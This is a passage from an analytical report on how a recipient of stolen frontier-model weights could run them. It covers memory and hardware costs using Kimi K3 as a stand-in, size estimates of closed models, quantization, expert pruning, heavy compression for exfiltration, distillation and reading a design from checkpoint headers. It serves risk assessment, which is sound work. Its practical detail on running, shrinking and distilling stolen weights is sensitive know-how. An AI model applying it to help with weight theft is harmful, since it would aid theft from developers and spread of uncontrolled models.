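| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,560 GB, as released |

K3 is about 40 times as large as the largest LLaMA, and its developer has already applied the compression that helped LLaMA most. Gerganov's program could cut 16-bit weights to 4 bits, but most of K3's weights start at 4 bits. Another fourfold cut would leave about one bit per weight. Unsloth's 594 GB version of K3 makes part of that cut and loses some quality, but it is still about 150 times the size of the file that ran on the Raspberry Pi.

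The software was also easier to write than it would be for a private model. Meta had published LLaMA's code and a paper about its design, so Gerganov could see which operations to perform and in what order. The design was a fairly standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Miqu was easier still, because it had the same design as Llama 2, which llama.cpp could already run. K3 needed new code for its unusual parts, even though Moonshot AI had published everything about them.

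Both leaks also began with copies the developer had given to outsiders. Meta had prepared LLaMA for researchers to run in their own labs, and Mistral had given customers a compact version of Miqu. Someone who broke into a closed developer's data center would more likely find files arranged for that company's chips and software.

Volunteers were also able to work on both models in public, and they shared their results on open websites. The Miqu files were still on Hugging Face about a year after the leak. If a government treated a stolen frontier model as a security threat, it could press such sites to remove the weights and any code written for them. Copies would survive elsewhere, but fewer skilled people would help improve them.

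The leaks are better evidence about how long a requirement for particular hardware lasts. Meta's code required Nvidia chips, and one programmer, Gerganov, removed that requirement within about a week of the leak. Once his program was online, anyone who could follow its instructions could use it. The same work let people run Miqu, the next leak, on the first day. Later recipients of a stolen model may therefore have an easier time running it than the original thief, if someone has already solved the software problems and shared the solution. They would still need enough memory for the weights.

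## Whether recipients can find enough memory to load the model

The memory a recipient needs depends first on how many parameters the stolen model has. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep that number secret for their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it from the models' answers to questions.

### How large closed models probably are

A model has to store facts like the year a particular bridge opened, because it can't reason its way to them the way it can to the answer to a math problem. Experiments suggest that models hold about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this limit to estimate the size of closed models. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. The easiest cover facts like the capital of Portugal, and the hardest cover facts like when a little-known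 museum opened or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on.

Li put the questions to open-weight models of known size and fitted a line to their scores:

score = α × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + β

The first version, from April 2026, used 89 models and found α = 0.147, so a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 points higher. Solving the equation for parameter count using GPT-5.5's score gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from roughly 3 trillion to nearly 30 trillion.

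Two critics, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran Li's code and found that its scoring didn't match the paper's description. Li deducted a point for every wrong answer, so a small model that guessed at everything could score below zero on the hard levels. According to the paper, those negative scores counted, but the code raised them to zero. This lifted the smallest models' average from about −0.39 to 0.05 and barely changed the largest models' scores. The line relating scores to model size became flatter, so a slightly better score implied a much larger model. Each extra point added 17 percent to the estimated size, compared with 9 percent when the negative scores counted.

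The critics also removed 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else in the field. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They don't trust the lower figure either, and take the drop as a sign that the estimates depend too much on choices in the method. They did confirm that factual recall rises steadily with size among open models.

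Li has since revised the paper. The current version doesn't penalize wrong answers, leaves out 89 ambiguous questions and uses 93 open models. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Above one trillion, the line is still based on only two open models. The method also underestimates the size of cautious models, because declining to answer earns no points. It estimates 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 892 billion for the older Opus 4.5, a difference Li attributes to Opus 4.8 refusing more often.

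A second method estimates only a model's minimum size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested how often models could supply the next word in 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 at least 111 billion. For the 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the test, the estimated minimum was 11 to 86 percent of the true size. If the same percentages hold for Opus 4.6, it has between 500 billion and 3.9 trillion parameters. Li's revised interval for that model is similar, at 503 billion to 5.1 trillion.

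Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated model size from response times and the probabilities that some services report for each token. On open models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates were off by about 53 percent on average. Their method took more than 200 billion tokens of queries for a model with billions of parameters. At $10 per million tokens, a single estimate would cost more than $2 million. Li's revised method had a similar median error, a factor of about 1.5, and needs only 1,400 questions.

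These results are consistent with the best closed models having anywhere from about one trillion to fifteen trillion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion, well within that range, so it's a reasonable stand-in, though a stolen model could be several times larger. The table shows how much storage the weights alone would take up.

| Parameters | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
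| 1.5 trillion (GPT-5.5, critics' estimate) | 3 TB | 1.5 TB | 0.75 TB | 0.38 TB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 0.7 TB |
| 4.7 trillion (GPT-5.5, Li's revised estimate) | 9.4 TB | 4.7 TB | 2.4 TB | 1.2 TB |
| 10 trillion | 20 TB | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2.5 TB |

Actual files are larger, especially at the lowest precisions, because their makers keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. One "2-bit" build of K3 averages 2.67 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 3.3 TB.

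### Machines that have held Kimi K3

A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators has about 1.57 TB of fast memory, and the released K3 takes up 1.56 TB. The weights would just about fit, but they would leave almost no memory for the intermediate results a model has to store for the text it has processed and generated so far. K3 needs unusually little memory for these results because many of its layers store a fixed amount of data however long the text gets. A stolen model with ordinary attention layers could need much more for long documents.

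So people with a single server use a smaller build. GrEarl published the 2.67-bit build in *Kimi-K3-GGUF* the day after K3's release, without owning a machine that could run it. Another user loaded it on a rented Amazon server with eight B200s. It took up 933 GB, was ready to answer about 110 seconds after launch, and generated 17.5 to 17.8 tokens per second.

People with similar or better chips later reported faster speeds. Unsloth says in a post on its *Kimi-K3-GGUF* page that its 1-bit build runs at 36 tokens per second on only four B200s. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports the highest speeds. With K3's original 4-bit weights on 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300 accelerators, it reports 118 tokens per second for one user, or 370 with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together.

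Some people have run large models without data-center hardware. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a test by Alex Ziskind, who linked four Apple desktop computers, each with 512 GB of memory. Together, the computers held an 817 GB build of K3 with all of its experts. The cluster took about four hours to handle a detailed request for a web application, while a cloud service running other models took 15 minutes.

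One such Mac can run a build with some of the experts removed. In *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF*, hellohazime reports running this 441 GB build at about 3 tokens per second. It is meant for programming in English, and its maker expects it to do badly in Chinese and Japanese. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes another home computer, with 768 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards.

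| Machine | Build of Kimi K3 | Tokens per second | Time to write 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB300 accelerators | 1,560 GB, as released | 118 | 6 seconds |
| 4 B200 accelerators | about 600 GB, 1-bit | 36 | 19 seconds |
| 8 B200 accelerators | 933 GB, 2-bit | 17.5 | 38 seconds |
| 4 Mac Studios | 817 GB | 14.7 | 45 seconds |
| Home computer with 2 gaming cards | 2-bit | 4 | 3 minutes |
| 1 Mac Studio | 441 GB, pruned | 3 | 4 minutes |

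These times don't include the time K3 takes to process the prompt or to generate its reasoning, which always comes before the answer and can be much longer.

### Renting or buying the memory

Renting is the easiest way to get a terabyte of fast memory for a few hours, but renting a server for only one user is wasteful. At 17.5 tokens per second, the eight-accelerator server produces 63,000 tokens an hour. If it rents for $100 an hour, each thousand tokens costs about $1.60, more than 300 times RAND's estimate for a machine that many users share. For someone who needs one long answer, $100 is still a small obstacle. A recipient may worry more about putting stolen files on a cloud company's computers, where the company or the police might find them.

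Owning the hardware avoids that risk. MindStudio puts each of Ziskind's Macs at around $16,000, so the cluster of four cost about $64,000. A criminal group with some money could afford either one Mac or the cluster. But MindStudio reports that Apple has discontinued that Mac and that its successors' prices are unclear. Someone who receives a stolen model now may have to find a used Mac or a different kind of machine. Unsloth's guide to Moonshot AI's K3 suggests Nvidia's DGX Station workstation or a Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 GB of memory.

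Old servers might be cheaper. In the Hugging Face thread *cpu + ram, no gpu*, a user says that anyone can build a second-hand machine with four Intel processors and 3 TB of memory for about $10,000. That would hold all of K3 as released. But the user doesn't provide a receipt or report a speed, and was asking for help making K3 run better on such a machine. K3 may not have run without a GPU at all at first. GrEarl warned in July that the early version of llama.cpp with K3 support crashed when loading the model without one.

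Memory for a model of K3's size therefore costs tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps less. A model with 10 trillion parameters would be harder to load. Even at 2.67 bits per weight, it would need more than two servers with eight B200s each, or seven Macs with 512 GB each. Ziskind's method requires the number of machines to be a power of two, so it would take eight Macs, costing about $128,000.

### How fast the same machines could go

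The first speeds may understate what the hardware can do, because people wrote the software in days. The single Mac allows a check, because hellohazime removed experts from Unsloth's 594 GB build and left the remaining ones unchanged.

Removing 256 of the 896 experts in each layer saved 152.6 GB, so one expert per layer takes up about 0.6 GB across the whole model. A token uses 16 per layer, or 9.5 GB. All 896 would take up 534 GB, which leaves 60 GB of the original build for the parts that every token uses. The Mac's chip, Apple's M3 Ultra, reads memory at 819 GB per second, according to Willison, which gives:

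bytes read per token ≈ 60 + 9.5 ≈ 70 GB

ceiling ≈ 819 ÷ 70 ≈ 12 tokens per second

The measured speed was a quarter of that. Pruning lets the model fit in memory but doesn't make it faster, since each token still uses 16 experts per layer.

New software doesn't explain the whole gap. In a user's benchmark on oMLX, a 3.3-bit build of the older, smaller Kimi K2.6 generated 21.2 tokens per second on the same kind of Mac. If K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, like K2.5 before it, the Mac has to read about 13 GB per token and could generate at most 62 tokens per second, so K2.6 reached about a third of its maximum speed. At a third of its own maximum, the pruned K3 would generate 4 tokens per second instead of 3. Better software might raise the speed further, but this build can't exceed 12 tokens per second on this machine.

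The B200s had much more room for improvement. By GrEarl's breakdown of the file, each token requires reading about 51 GB. A single B200 reads roughly 8,000 GB per second, enough for about 155 tokens per second, but eight of them produced only 17.5. Unsloth got 36 tokens per second from four B200s. If Unsloth used the 594 GB build, it had to read more per token, about 70 GB. Both used the same chips, so most of the improvement probably came from the software and its settings. A recipient with access to such a server could expect the same files to run faster after other people had spent a few months improving the software.

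### Running a model that doesn't fit

A recipient without enough GPU memory can use offloading. The usual setup keeps the parts of the model that every token needs on a GPU and puts the experts, of which each token uses only a few, in ordinary memory, or on disk if that runs out.

Unsloth's guides to Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters, show that it runs much more slowly when it has to read from disk. Unsloth expected a 1.8-bit build to generate 5 to 10 tokens per second on a machine with at least 250 GB of combined GPU and ordinary memory. With less, the program has to fetch experts from disk, and the speed drops below one token per second. These figures are rough, since for a machine with one 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of ordinary memory, the K2 guide gives about 5 tokens per second, while the later guide to K2 Thinking gives 1 to 2.

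People have since written programs that read only the experts needed for each token from the drive. Willison described this approach in March 2026, when a user had just run Kimi K2.5 on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. Someone else used it to run a model with 397 billion parameters on an iPhone, at 0.6 tokens per second.

K3 is a harder case, but Bambini's *The WASTE inference engine* describes running it on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, with no experts removed. The program re-encodes the experts at 3 bits per weight and keeps 27 GB of always-needed parts in memory. According to the developers' post on Moonshot AI's download page, K3 needs about 17 GB of expert data per token and the laptop's drive can deliver 12.8 GB per second, so reading the data from the drive takes about 1.3 seconds per token if none of the experts are already in memory. The measured speed was 0.32 to 0.34 tokens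 per second, or about three seconds per token. At that speed, a 500-word answer would take 34 minutes. With the model on an ordinary USB drive, each token took 13 seconds.

Adding drives speeds up the model, with diminishing returns. On Hacker News, a developer called Argonautlabs reported 1 token per second on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, reading K3's experts at their original precision from the internal drive and three external ones. One drive gave 57 percent of that speed, and two gave 78 percent. The developer uses the setup for reports that run unattended and says it's no good for chat.

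Long prompts are a bigger problem for these laptops than slow writing. Argonautlabs waited 6.3 minutes for the first token of an answer to a 512-token prompt. The coding agent that hellohazime connected to the Mac Studio begins with about 24,000 tokens of instructions. The Mac Studio processes prompts at about 47 tokens per second, so it would need less than nine minutes for these instructions, while the laptop would need almost five hours at Argonautlabs's rate. The developer thinks better scheduling could fix much of this, because the program currently reads the same experts from the drives repeatedly while it processes a prompt. Until that is fixed, a recipient with only a laptop could ask a stolen model short questions but would struggle to use it as an agent that reads files and tries things out.

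### How soon frontier performance reaches home computers

People who think model size will soon stop mattering sometimes point to how fast small models catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on one high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. It added that small models may be tuned to do well on benchmarks, so the real lag could be longer. Alibaba also says its 27-billion-parameter model from April 2026 beat the company's much larger flagship at coding.

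The lag measures how long it takes someone to train a smaller successor with similar scores, so it doesn't mean that the large model itself will fit on a gaming card within a year. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, and Unsloth's smallest build of K3 is more than 18 times that size.

The successor may also contain less factual knowledge. Earlier research found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance on reasoning benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. Li looked for the same trend in factual recall among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At that pace, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month, but they rose by about 0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Benjamin and Lawrence tested an earlier version of this result in several ways, and it held up each time.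 A small new model can therefore roughly match a large old one at reasoning and still lack many of the rare facts the old one contains. For a thief who wants specialist knowledge, the large stolen model could stay useful for longer than the benchmark lag suggests.

The same model becomes easier to load only if high-memory machines get cheaper or more common. That isn't guaranteed. Apple, for example, stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio.

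### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing fact is the parameter count and bits per weight of one current closed model. A developer could disclose these without revealing anything else about the design. If the model had 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, the machines that run K3 would be enough. With 15 trillion parameters, even a 2-bit version would take up about 4 TB, and nobody has shown a model of that size running on hardware a small group could easily buy.

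If developers don't disclose their models' sizes, K3 could still show how far to trust the estimates. Li's line includes only two open models above one trillion parameters, and adding K3, at 2.8 trillion, would extend it well past them. K3.1 Pro would be an even better test because it has the same number of parameters as K3 but much more training. If the size estimates based on Li's questions were clearly different for the two models, training could also explain some of the apparent size of GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5.

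## How much ability survives when a model is shrunk to fit

Most of the cheaper machines that have run K3 used a shrunken copy. Someone with a stolen model of that size would also have to choose between shrinking it and using more expensive machines, and a shrunken copy is useful only if it can still do what they want. People shrink models by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization), by deleting some of the weights, or by training a smaller model to imitate the large one. There is far more evidence on quantization than on the other two methods.

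### Rounding weights to fewer bits

Like K3's own format, most quantization formats give a block of weights one shared scale. In a common 4-bit format, each weight becomes a small whole number, and Unsloth gives the formula that turns the stored numbers back into weights:

weight ≈ stored whole number × scale of the block

Suppose a block contains the four weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.08 and −0.70. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, for example −8 to 7. The weight with the largest magnitude, −0.70, sets the scale at 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. Dividing each weight by 0.10 and rounding gives 4, −1, 1 and −7. Two bits can represent only four whole numbers, for example −2 to 1, so the scale rises to 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.35.

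| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Stored at 2 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.35 |
| −0.13 | −1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | −2 | −0.70 |

Over the whole block, the error at 4 bits is about 5 percent of the size of the weights, and at 2 bits it is about 20 percent. At 2 bits the two smallest weights round to zero, because one large weight in the block makes the scale too coarse to represent them.

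Better methods search for a good scale instead of taking it from the largest weight. GrEarl tried six candidates for each small group of K3's weights and kept the one with the smallest squared error. This reduced the 2.67-bit build's error, measured against K3's own 4-bit weights, from 33 to 28 percent without making the file larger. The conversion took 38.5 minutes on rented GPUs and cost about $7.66, excluding the work of getting the conversion right. GrEarl's first upload could not load, and nobody had measured the new build's perplexity or run it on a standard benchmark.

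Below 2 bits per weight, rounding each weight separately stops working. Another volunteer, qtum, tried a format that keeps only the sign of each weight and one scale for every 128 weights. This shrank K3 to about 500 GB but made it useless. The "1-bit" builds that do work use 1.56 bits per weight, including the scales. They store each group of eight weights as a reference to one of 2,048 fixed patterns.

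### Spending bits where errors do most harm

Rounding damages some parts of a model much more than others, so the makers of good builds vary the precision from layer to layer, which Unsloth calls dynamic quantization. In K3, the experts hold 2.72 trillion of the text model's 2.78 trillion parameters, so everything else can stay fairly precise without making the file much larger.

The output layer is an obvious candidate for extra precision, because its errors go straight into the probabilities of the next token and no later layer can average them out. GrEarl stored it at 8.5 bits per weight, which made the file 0.06 percent larger. qtum left the router at 32 bits because a mistake there sends a token to the wrong experts. It also gave extra bits to the shared experts, since every token passes through them.

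To find out which weights matter most, makers run sample text through the full model and record how strongly each part responds. This took qtum about 11 hours for K3. The conversion preserves the abilities that the sample text uses, while others degrade. For that reason, qtum made a quarter of the sample Chinese. A recipient who cares about one subject could likewise include more text on it.

### Why a 4-bit model has less left to squeeze

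Moonshot AI trained K3 with 4-bit rounding in the later stages, so the weights adapted to it. Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF* describes the same situation, where the experts make up 96 percent of the model and are already stored at 4.25 bits per weight. Storing the experts in a wider format would add bytes but no information.

Alibaba released its largest Qwen3.8 model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, at 16 bits per weight. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* reports that the model shrinks from 4.9 TB to 508 GB in the same 1-bit format that shrinks K3 from 1.56 TB to 594 GB. The cut is 90 percent for Qwen and 62 percent for K3, but both end up at about 1.7 bits per weight. So a developer who keeps a model at 16 bits makes the stolen file up to four times as large but doesn't enlarge the smallest usable copy, whose size depends much more on the number of parameters.

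The damage also grows faster as the number of bits falls. In *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF*, ubergarm measured perplexity at six sizes of K3's predecessor, which was also released at 4 bits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Cutting the model from 584 to 417 GB raised its perplexity from 1.84 to 1.98. Cutting it by a similar amount again, to 235 GB, raised its perplexity to 3.33, and ubergarm labels that build "only for the desperate".

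### What the K3 measurements mean

Unsloth's guide to Moonshot AI's K3 compares several builds with the full model:

| Size of build | Picks the same next token as the full model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 594 GB | 78.9% | 2.58 |
| 649 GB | 81.2% | 2.36 |
| 711 GB | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| 861 GB | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| 1,560 GB (full) | 100% | 1.46 |

The test behind the middle column gives the shrunk model and the full model the same text and checks at each point whether they rank the same token as most likely. The 594 GB build disagrees with the full model about once every five tokens, and the 861 GB build about once every ten. Many of these disagreements are harmless, such as "big" instead of "large", but others could flip a sign in a calculation or end an answer early.

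Perplexity compares the model with a real text instead of with another model. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that was always certain and right would score 1. The full K3 scored 1.46, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 69 percent (1 ÷ 1.46). That probability falls to 58 percent for the 861 GB build and 39 percent for the 594 GB build.

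The results depend heavily on the test text. qtum tested the full model and Unsloth's 594 GB build on 12 short Wikipedia passages and got 1.35 and 1.88, a rise of 40 percent. Unsloth's own figures show a rise of 77 percent. Both tests show that the smallest build is clearly worse.

A file's size is a poor guide to its quality. Unsloth found that a competing build of 618.9 GB, slightly larger than Unsloth's own smallest one, had a perplexity of 54.6, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of less than 2 percent. An even larger competing build, at 725 GB, did worse, with a perplexity of 96. Unsloth has an interest in making rivals look bad, but a gap this large can't be a matter of opinion. Recipients who can't make their own build depend on the skill of whoever made theirs, and some would get a broken model without knowing why.

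Both measures can be poor guides to task accuracy. When edmcman gave 500 coding tasks to a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, a 5-bit build solved 194 and the full model solved 181. The full model probably wasn't worse at programming, but it ran out of time on 275 tasks, many more than the quantized builds did. When tasks have a time limit, speed can matter more than small losses of precision.

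vcruz305 published a 330 GB build of K3, less than one bit per weight, that picks the same next token as the full model 74 percent of the time. By the uploader's figures, it solves 94.5 percent of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, the same as the full model. It scores 79.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 85 for the full model, and 92.5 against 96 on the AIME mathematics contest. The uploader hasn't disclosed how the build was made, so these scores need independent confirmation. Even if the scores are right, exercises like HumanEval need only a few lines of code, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate.

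### Long reasoning and agent work

A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token becomes input for the next. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that small errors can build up until they change the final answer, an effect that tests of single tokens miss.

Storing a model's weights at 4 bits seems to reduce its ability only slightly. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming, and found essentially no loss of accuracy at 4 bits but a significant risk of lower accuracy with fewer bits.

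How much ability a model loses at 3 bits depends on its size. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 17.5 to 4.5 percent, while the average length of its reasoning rose from 19,100 to 38,800 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model lost 4 percent on average with the same method.

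Researchers disagree about whether quantized models generally write more. The 2025 study found no increase. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), which also covered agents that use tools, found that 4-bit and 3-bit models often kept their accuracy but reasoned for longer, even when they got the answer right. The results may differ because the studies used different models and methods. If the newer result holds for a stolen model, the extra tokens would offset part of the speed a recipient gains from smaller weights.

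The clearest test of agent work is *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (August 2026), for which Migdał spent about $3,000 running four sizes of a 27-billion-parameter model, and later two 1-bit builds, on standard benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, the 17 GB 4-bit build matched the 55 GB original. The 10.7 GB 2-bit build did noticeably worse and used about a quarter more tokens on the tasks both solved, but Migdał still put it at the level of Claude Opus 4.7.

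The 1-bit builds did about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. They did worse when allowed to reason longer, because they more often used up all their tokens without answering. Unsloth, which made the files, warns against using 1-bit builds of this model as agents, saying that they get stuck in loops, fail to call tools, and keep only general knowledge. It also concedes that its usual score doesn't show this. A build that chose the same next token as the original model 77 percent of the time scored only about 8 percent when Unsloth compared 32 tokens in a row.

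Larger models have done much better than this at next-token scores close to the 594 GB K3's 78.9 percent. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* lists a 1-bit build of a 125-billion-parameter model that picks the same token as the full model 77 percent of the time. Unsloth reports that a 1-bit build of this model solves 54 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of long software jobs, and 68 percent of those in Terminal-Bench. A 1-bit build of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solves 66 percent of DeepSWE, while the full 27-billion-parameter Qwen solves 42 percent, so a large model at about one bit can beat a small one at full precision.

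These results are less impressive than they look. Unsloth doesn't give the full models' scores on the same tests, so how much ability they lost in compression is unknown. The "1-bit" build of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also keeps some large lookup tables at 4 bits or more, so its label exaggerates how far it has been compressed.

An older test shows scores falling at each step from 5 bits to 1. David Sluys, a volunteer, ran most of the tests of DeepSeek V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of code editing in several programming languages. Unsloth reports that with reasoning switched off, the model scored 70.7 percent at 5 bits, 69.7 at 4, 68.4 at 3, 65.8 at 2 and 55.7 at 1. Unsloth also reports 76.1 percent for the full model and 75.6 for a 3-bit build with reasoning on.

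In the same table, the 1-bit version of DeepSeek V3.1 scored below the 59.6 percent of Qwen3 235B, a free model with about a third as many parameters. Someone who had to shrink a stolen model that far could do better with a smaller free one.

K3 is much larger than any model in these tests. If size keeps helping, its 594 GB build should still program well, but the 861 GB build looks much safer for long jobs. Unsloth has also tried formats narrower than the 594 GB build's. On a large model whose size and scores match K3's, the narrowest format produced a 466 GB build that picked the same next token as the original only 66 percent of the time.

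### Deleting experts

A mixture-of-experts model can also be shrunk by expert pruning, which deletes the experts that contribute least to a chosen kind of work. The router then selects from those that remain.

K3 uses its experts unevenly. While qtum ran sample text through it, the busiest expert in one layer processed 57,948 tokens and the least busy only 52. qtum ranked the experts by how much activity passed through them and deleted 64 of the 896 in each layer. This reduced a 580 GB build to 540 GB and raised its perplexity from 1.92 to 1.96, a difference well within the margin of error. Spot checks in Chinese and programming also went well.

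hellohazime went further and kept 640 experts per layer, choosing them with a sample of English text and computer code. The resulting 441 GB build, which fits on a single Mac Studio, attempted eight programming jobs from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid freelance work. It solved five:

- It solved all three jobs that an older Kimi model, K2.7, had already solved.
- It solved two of the five cheapest jobs that a 2-bit build of K2.7 had failed.

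Five out of eight is an encouraging result for a model missing more than a quarter of its experts, but it doesn't show how much ability the deletion removed. The full K3 wasn't tested on the same eight jobs, and a weaker model was already known to be capable of three of them. Running the full set of 198 jobs would take weeks at the Mac's speed. The download page also contradicts itself, stating elsewhere that only three jobs were run.

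hellohazime lists a lot that nobody had tested: perplexity, MMLU or any other standard benchmark, prompts longer than about 30,000 tokens, images, and agent sessions lasting days. The damage to Chinese and Japanese is probably severe, because someone else's pruned K3, made with a similar sample, lost its Chinese completely.

Keeping more experts at low precision seems to work better than keeping fewer at higher precision. Two 4-bit builds with 242 to 326 experts per layer failed on a request that hellohazime's 640-expert build handled correctly, and at least one of the two repeated itself endlessly.

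Losing Japanese may not matter to a recipient with one purpose, but pruning might also remove rare technical knowledge. An expert that is idle in ordinary English and code may hold the chemistry or obscure software detail that made the stolen model valuable. A recipient could add such material to the sample, but would have to know in advance what to include.

### Small files that still need a large machine

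Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed weights much more tightly by dropping the requirement that the compressed model run. They reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 1.15 bits per weight, which they describe as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They then expanded the model to its full size and trained it on a billion tokens to repair the damage. Its MMLU score fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent.

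The retraining alone can't explain that score. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing. The compressed file must therefore have preserved most of what the model knew. But the repaired model was still worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text. Its average loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, a 50 percent increase in perplexity.

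This kind of compression shrinks the stored file but not the memory a recipient needs to use the model. Before use, the recipient has to restore every weight and retrain the model, and training takes more memory than running it. For a model of K3's size, the expanded weights alone would fill 5.6 TB at 16 bits. Memory isn't the constraint for a recipient who can do that. They could quantize the repaired model afterward, but it would lose as much ability as any other quantized model.

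It is also unclear how well the method works on large models. A 7-billion-parameter model with only 50 million tokens of retraining fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent on MMLU at about 1.5 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base that estimate on how closely the restored weights match the originals. They didn't test whether such a model could still answer questions.

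### Training a smaller model on the stolen one's output

In distillation, the recipient leaves the large model unchanged, collects many of its answers, and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. The smaller model can have a familiar design and run on ordinary hardware, so it avoids most of the problems of running the original.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. That is a small loss for a model that has a twentieth of the parameters and fits on a gaming graphics card when stored at 4 bits per parameter. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 percent.

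Mathematics is a favorable case, however. A small student can learn a way of reasoning from examples, but Li's tests suggest that it has far less room for facts. A student trained on a stolen model's chemistry answers would learn the topics those answers covered and miss much of the rest. DeepSeek's results also come mainly from exam and programming questions, which are weak evidence of how well a model would perform as an agent working for hours.

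Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through a public service usually perform much worse than their teachers. Someone who receives the stolen weights has better training data for distillation, because they can record the model's full probabilities for every token as well as its text.

The time and money that distillation takes depend on who runs the teacher. If 800,000 answers average 5,000 tokens each, the teacher has to write 4 billion tokens. That would cost $20,000 at RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, but it would take about seven years at the 17.5 tokens per second that one early user got from K3 on eight B200s. Distillation therefore suits a recipient who can already serve the large model efficiently. Once one such recipient has done it, everyone further down the chain could get a small model that needs no special hardware, though it would be weaker than the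 stolen one.

### Testing a shrunken K3

The missing experiment is to give the same long tasks to the full K3, the 861 GB build, the 594 GB build and the pruned 441 GB build, with the same time limit and several attempts at each task. This would be simple, though not cheap. The full model's scores of 67.5 percent on DeepSWE and 88.3 percent on Terminal-Bench provide a starting point.

The British and American institutes could run a more direct test by putting the 594 GB build through their simulated attack on a company network, in which the full K3 got about halfway on average. If the smaller build got about as far, quantization would remove much of the memory barrier for one of the uses people worry about most. If it got stuck after a few steps, recipients would need at least the larger build and the more expensive machine it requires.

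The test should also include the best free model that runs on the same machine, because a stolen model gives its recipients something new only if it still beats that model after being shrunk to fit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, already scores 66 percent at 1 bit on a recent version of DeepSWE.

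## Whether a private design can be run without the developer's code

Within a day of the release of K3's weights, its first users had a program that could run it, but the people who wrote that program could read Moonshot AI's code. The maker of a closed model publishes no code, so a recipient of the stolen model has to get the code from the thief or work out the design from the model's files.

### What a checkpoint shows

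A checkpoint stores the weights in arrays, which are tables of numbers. GrEarl's build of K3 packs the text model into 2,573 of them. In common file formats, a short header lists every array's name, shape and number format. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, lists a tool that identifies a model's family from this header without downloading any weights. The names often show what each array is for, and the shapes show the layer width and the number of experts. Many developers keep a settings file of a few kilobytes next to the weights, with details such as the number of layers and attention heads.

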